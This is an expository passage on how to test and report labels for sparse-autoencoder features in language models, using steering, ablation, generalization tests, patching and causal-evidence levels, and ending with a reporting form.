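The Golden Gate Bridge experiment of 2024, in which the model's replies identified it as the bridge, tested Freiesleben's second condition, although a different research group ran it. The Anthropic team had chosen the label by looking only at inputs that activated the feature, and then forced the feature on in a conversation where it was inactive, so the effect was independent evidence for the label. But the team set the feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, so the experiment showed what the feature can do at an extreme level more than what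 it normally does.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team also pushed the code-error feature strongly negative on a program with a bug, and the model predicted the output that the program would have produced without the bug. When they also added the symbol that prompts for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program correctly, though the team cautions that this depended on details of the prompt. The rewriting fits the label "there is a mistake here" better than "print an error message", since a feature that only triggered error messages would have no obvious connection with repairing code.

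Another feature fires on functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. Forcing it on for code with no addition made the model respond as if the code added numbers. These are strong individual results, but the team picked several of the features because they were easy to interpret, so they are weak evidence of how often steering works.

Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available autoencoders with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Their main example was the coffee latent in layer 18 that also fires on German and Japanese text. They wrote four sentences at each of four levels of relevance to coffee, and the latent's activation rose with each level. When they steered the model with this latent at a strength of 2, it continued "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

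They also steered the latent negatively, with a strength of −2, on a prompt about something in a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The unsteered model answered "100% Arabica coffee" and the steered one "100% natural". This result is more useful than the first because steering removed "Arabica" as well as "coffee", and we would not expect a latent for the letters "coff" to suppress "Arabica".

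By contrast, the latent in layer 29 that fires on "coff" seemed to follow spelling. Given a prompt about five people at a funeral lowering something, the unsteered model supplied "coffin". With the latent steered at a strength of −20, the model wrote "casket". We would expect this if the latent represented spelling, but not if it represented coffee or coffins. A latent labelled "Morocco" also seemed to follow spelling. Raising it changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, but it also made the model repeat the word "morning" when describing someone's day.

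Other latents were harder to control:

| Label | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | Favourite sport is baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at strength 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | Favourite drink is a margarita | Coffee at strength 5, hot tea first and coffee later at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Example of a bird is a hummingbird | American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10 |

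At strength 8, the second of these also began to damage the model's grammar. Some latents had no visible effect below a strength of 10. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it usually did little. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects.

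Part of this apparent fragility could come from how the team measured the effects. They generated one short continuation for each setting, choosing words partly at random with a fixed seed. With this method, a small change in the probabilities can change the chosen word from "baseball" to "soccer" even if the probability of "tennis" rose more than either. Recording the probability of "tennis" at each strength would show whether it rose steadily. The measurement method wouldn't explain the damaged grammar or the mislabelled latents, though.

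Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. They argue, reasonably, that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to use steering for safety. An earlier Anthropic study of 29 features found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's general abilities. Ronge and colleagues point out that this could mean some of the features had little effect on anything.

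### New kinds of input

A label should also hold for text unlike the text that suggested it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* for answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information available. Answerability is a good test because it takes such different forms. A question about a date is unanswerable if the passage doesn't mention the date, an equation if it contains a variable with no value, and a question about a celebrity's age if the celebrity doesn't exist.

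The team used autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2. They searched for latents whose activity at the last token predicted whether a question was answerable, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard collection of passages and questions. For each of the best latents, they fitted only a scale and a threshold. They also trained ordinary linear probes on the same examples, then tested both the latents and the probes on four other datasets.

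On new SQuAD questions, the best layer-31 latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely:

| Dataset | Layer-31 latents that did best on SQuAD | Linear probe trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the style of SQuAD | A few matched the probe | Fairly good |
| Equations | Several did well | Good |
| Celebrities | A few did fairly well | Poor |
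| Yes-or-no questions | Poor | High variation between training samples |

Heindrich and colleagues report that on text from outside SQuAD, the latents' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probes'. Combining several latents improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. When the team searched on the yes-or-no questions instead, the latents they found often transferred even less well. Every unanswerable question in that dataset pairs a passage with a question from a similar example, so a latent could do well by detecting mismatched pairs.

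A researcher with only the SQuAD results might have labelled these latents "unanswerable question", which would have been too broad for many of them. "The passage lacks the detail needed to answer the question" might have been closer. But we can't conclude that the model has no general feature for answerability. In layer 20, the team found latents that worked well on equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions, but these weren't the ones that worked on SQuAD. The model might represent several kinds of answerability separately, the autoencoder might have split one general feature into several latents, or the search might have missed a general latent.

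A deception monitor could fail the way the probes did. Scoring 90% on familiar text didn't guarantee that a probe would score well on unfamiliar text, even though the intended concept was the same. Testing the monitor on another dataset would help only if that dataset differed from the first in the way that real deployments will.

### When inputs and outputs suggest different labels

Automatic labels usually describe the inputs that make a feature fire. A label could instead describe the feature's effect on the output, and the two descriptions may not match. Ronge and colleagues point out that the original Anthropic paper compared a feature's activation, the effect of removing it, and a quick estimate of that effect called attribution. The effect of removal correlated much better with attribution than with activation, so how strongly a feature fires on a word is a fairly poor guide to how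 much it influences the next word.

We supposed earlier that the letters "coff" activate F and that later layers use F to predict "barista" and "espresso". F then has two such descriptions. We would label it "the letters 'coff'" based on its inputs and "coffee" based on its outputs. Both labels are correct, because they describe different things about F, namely what activates it and what it does.

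When a feature's input and output descriptions disagree, a good first check is whether they cover the same conditions. An input description based on the strongest firings may miss most of what activates the feature, and an output description based on extreme steering may reflect activity that never occurs naturally. A fairer comparison is to remove the feature on a range of inputs where it normally fires and record which predictions change. If the disagreement disappears, one of the original descriptions was probably wrong.

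If the input and output descriptions still disagree, it is best to report both, since the input description matters more for a monitor, which has to fire on the right texts, and the output description matters more for steering.

Whether the feature represents the letters or coffee depends on the theory, since Neander's rule favours the letters and Millikan's favours coffee. Ronge and colleagues prefer to set such questions aside and study how manipulating a feature changes the output. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs after testing their effects on patients, without fully understanding how the drugs work. This approach makes sense for steering in conditions that resemble the tests, but it works less well for a deception monitor, which will be used on cases the tests didn't include.

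### What interventions can miss

#### Compensation

Removing a component may have little effect because other components compensate. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later parts of the network partly compensated for the loss of attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines the component's contribution with the way the rest of the network responds to its removal.

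Interventions on brains can be misleading. When researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a period of disruption. The sudden silencing also disturbs other parts of the circuit, so its effect exaggerates how much the song depends on that region.

One way to look for compensation in a network is to remove components together as well as one at a time. Suppose the model has a second coffee feature, E, and a researcher gets these hypothetical results on passages about coffee.

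| Removed | Rise in loss per firing |
|---|---|
| F only | 0.05 |
| E only | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.30 |

If F and E made separate contributions, removing both would have an effect of about 0.07. The much larger figure suggests that each compensates when the other is removed, so F matters more than ablating it alone implies. Ronge and colleagues found five latents with labels about coffee in a single layer, so seeing no change after removing one of them would not show that the model does not use it.

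Neuroscientists used the same approach on a region that helps mice plan movements. After they silenced it in one half of the brain, its pattern of activity soon recovered, but the pattern did not recover after they silenced the region in both halves. This suggested that each half could restore the other's activity.

#### Mappings that are too flexible

Patching experiments often test a whole proposed algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model first decides whether a passage is about coffee, then uses the result to choose its next words. An alignment map links the result of the first step to a specific part of the model's activity. The researcher copies that part from the model's run on one passage into its run on another and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which it does.

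Most researchers allow only linear maps, though the method's underlying definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted.

A perfect score may show only how powerful the map is, and nothing about how the network works. If the network's internal state is different for every input, the state identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would have computed for that input. If the network also has a state that leads to each possible output, the map can turn a copied value into whichever state gives the required answer.

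On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues found maps that reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also found good matches for the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. Later in training, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score, so a map's complexity may contain information that the score doesn't.

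They call the resulting problem a dilemma. Restricting the test to linear maps makes it meaningful, but there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. More complex maps could find them, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

The theorem weakens claims of the form "we found a transformation of this layer under which the model has a coffee variable". Anyone who makes such a claim should report how complex the transformation is and what score the same search achieves on a network with random weights. The theorem gives no reason to doubt an intervention on F that removes a single fixed direction, because that involves no search for a flexible map.

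### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that interpretability claims should be no stronger than the causal evidence behind them. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three levels:

| Level | A claim about F at this level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | F's firing predicts that a passage is about coffee | Probes, records of firing |
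| Intervention | Removing F lowers the average probability of "espresso" on these passages | Ablation, patching, steering |
| Counterfactual | In this passage, the model would not have written "espresso" if F had been silent | Tests on the single case, with a model of what else stays fixed |

Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at a higher one. An automatic label that predicts when a feature fires provides only first-level evidence, however well it scores. Steering provides second-level evidence by showing that changing a direction changes the model's behaviour. In Joshi and colleagues' view, this still doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for the concept. The direction might combine several concepts, or it might affect behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The evidence would be stronger if the effect also held on other data and steering didn't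 change unrelated behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers describe their results, in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. The figure fell to 47% when they excused phrases that may be convention, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that might not be the only one. Language models did the rating, and seven of them given the same instructions produced figures from 34% to 66%, so it is hard to put much weight on the exact percentage. Joshi and colleagues add that the percentage measures the risk of misreading and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

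"Represents", the word that labels depend on, is the hardest to place at a level of causal evidence. The instructions for the raters put "represents" and "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Theories of content disagree about what "represents" requires, so the inconsistency may be more than an oversight. On Usher's theory, representing is a matter of association, while on a teleosemantic theory it also depends on training history, which no experiment on the finished model can supply. Matching a claim to a level of causal evidence is good practice, but the claim remains ambiguous until the researcher defines "represents".

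### A form for reporting a label

In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state what they measured, the levels of their method and their claim, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tried, and the limits of the result. The form below adapts these items to feature labels and adds entries for the unit and the theory of content. The last column treats F as an autoencoder latent and uses the invented results.

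| Item | What to state | Entry for F |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Model, layer and type of unit; for a latent, the autoencoder's size and whether the latent reappears with other seeds | One latent from one autoencoder; other seeds untested |
| Data | Source and number of inputs, and how the researcher chose them | 10,000 passages sorted by topic |
| Score | Precision, recall and a combined score, with sensitivity if available | "Coffee": precision 0.60, recall 0.90, F1 0.72 |
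| Rival labels tested | Their scores on the same data, and any that remain possible | "Hot drinks", F1 0.675; "coffee or coffins", F1 0.731; the letters "coff" unscored |
| Interventions | Type, strength, number of inputs, comparisons and failures | Ablation on 280 firings: loss rises by 0.05 nats per firing on coffee and 0.01 on other hot drinks, and falls by 0.01 on coffins; no steering or patching |
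| Theory of content assumed | The rule that decides which firings are errors | Millikan's: content is what later layers needed F to indicate when training selected it |

These entries support the claims that F's firing is associated with coffee and that F helps the model predict the passages about coffee in this sample. To say that F represents coffee, the researcher would also have to rely on the last row and assume that F had similar effects during training. A reader who prefers Neander's rule could accept every number in the form and still label F "the letters 'coff'".
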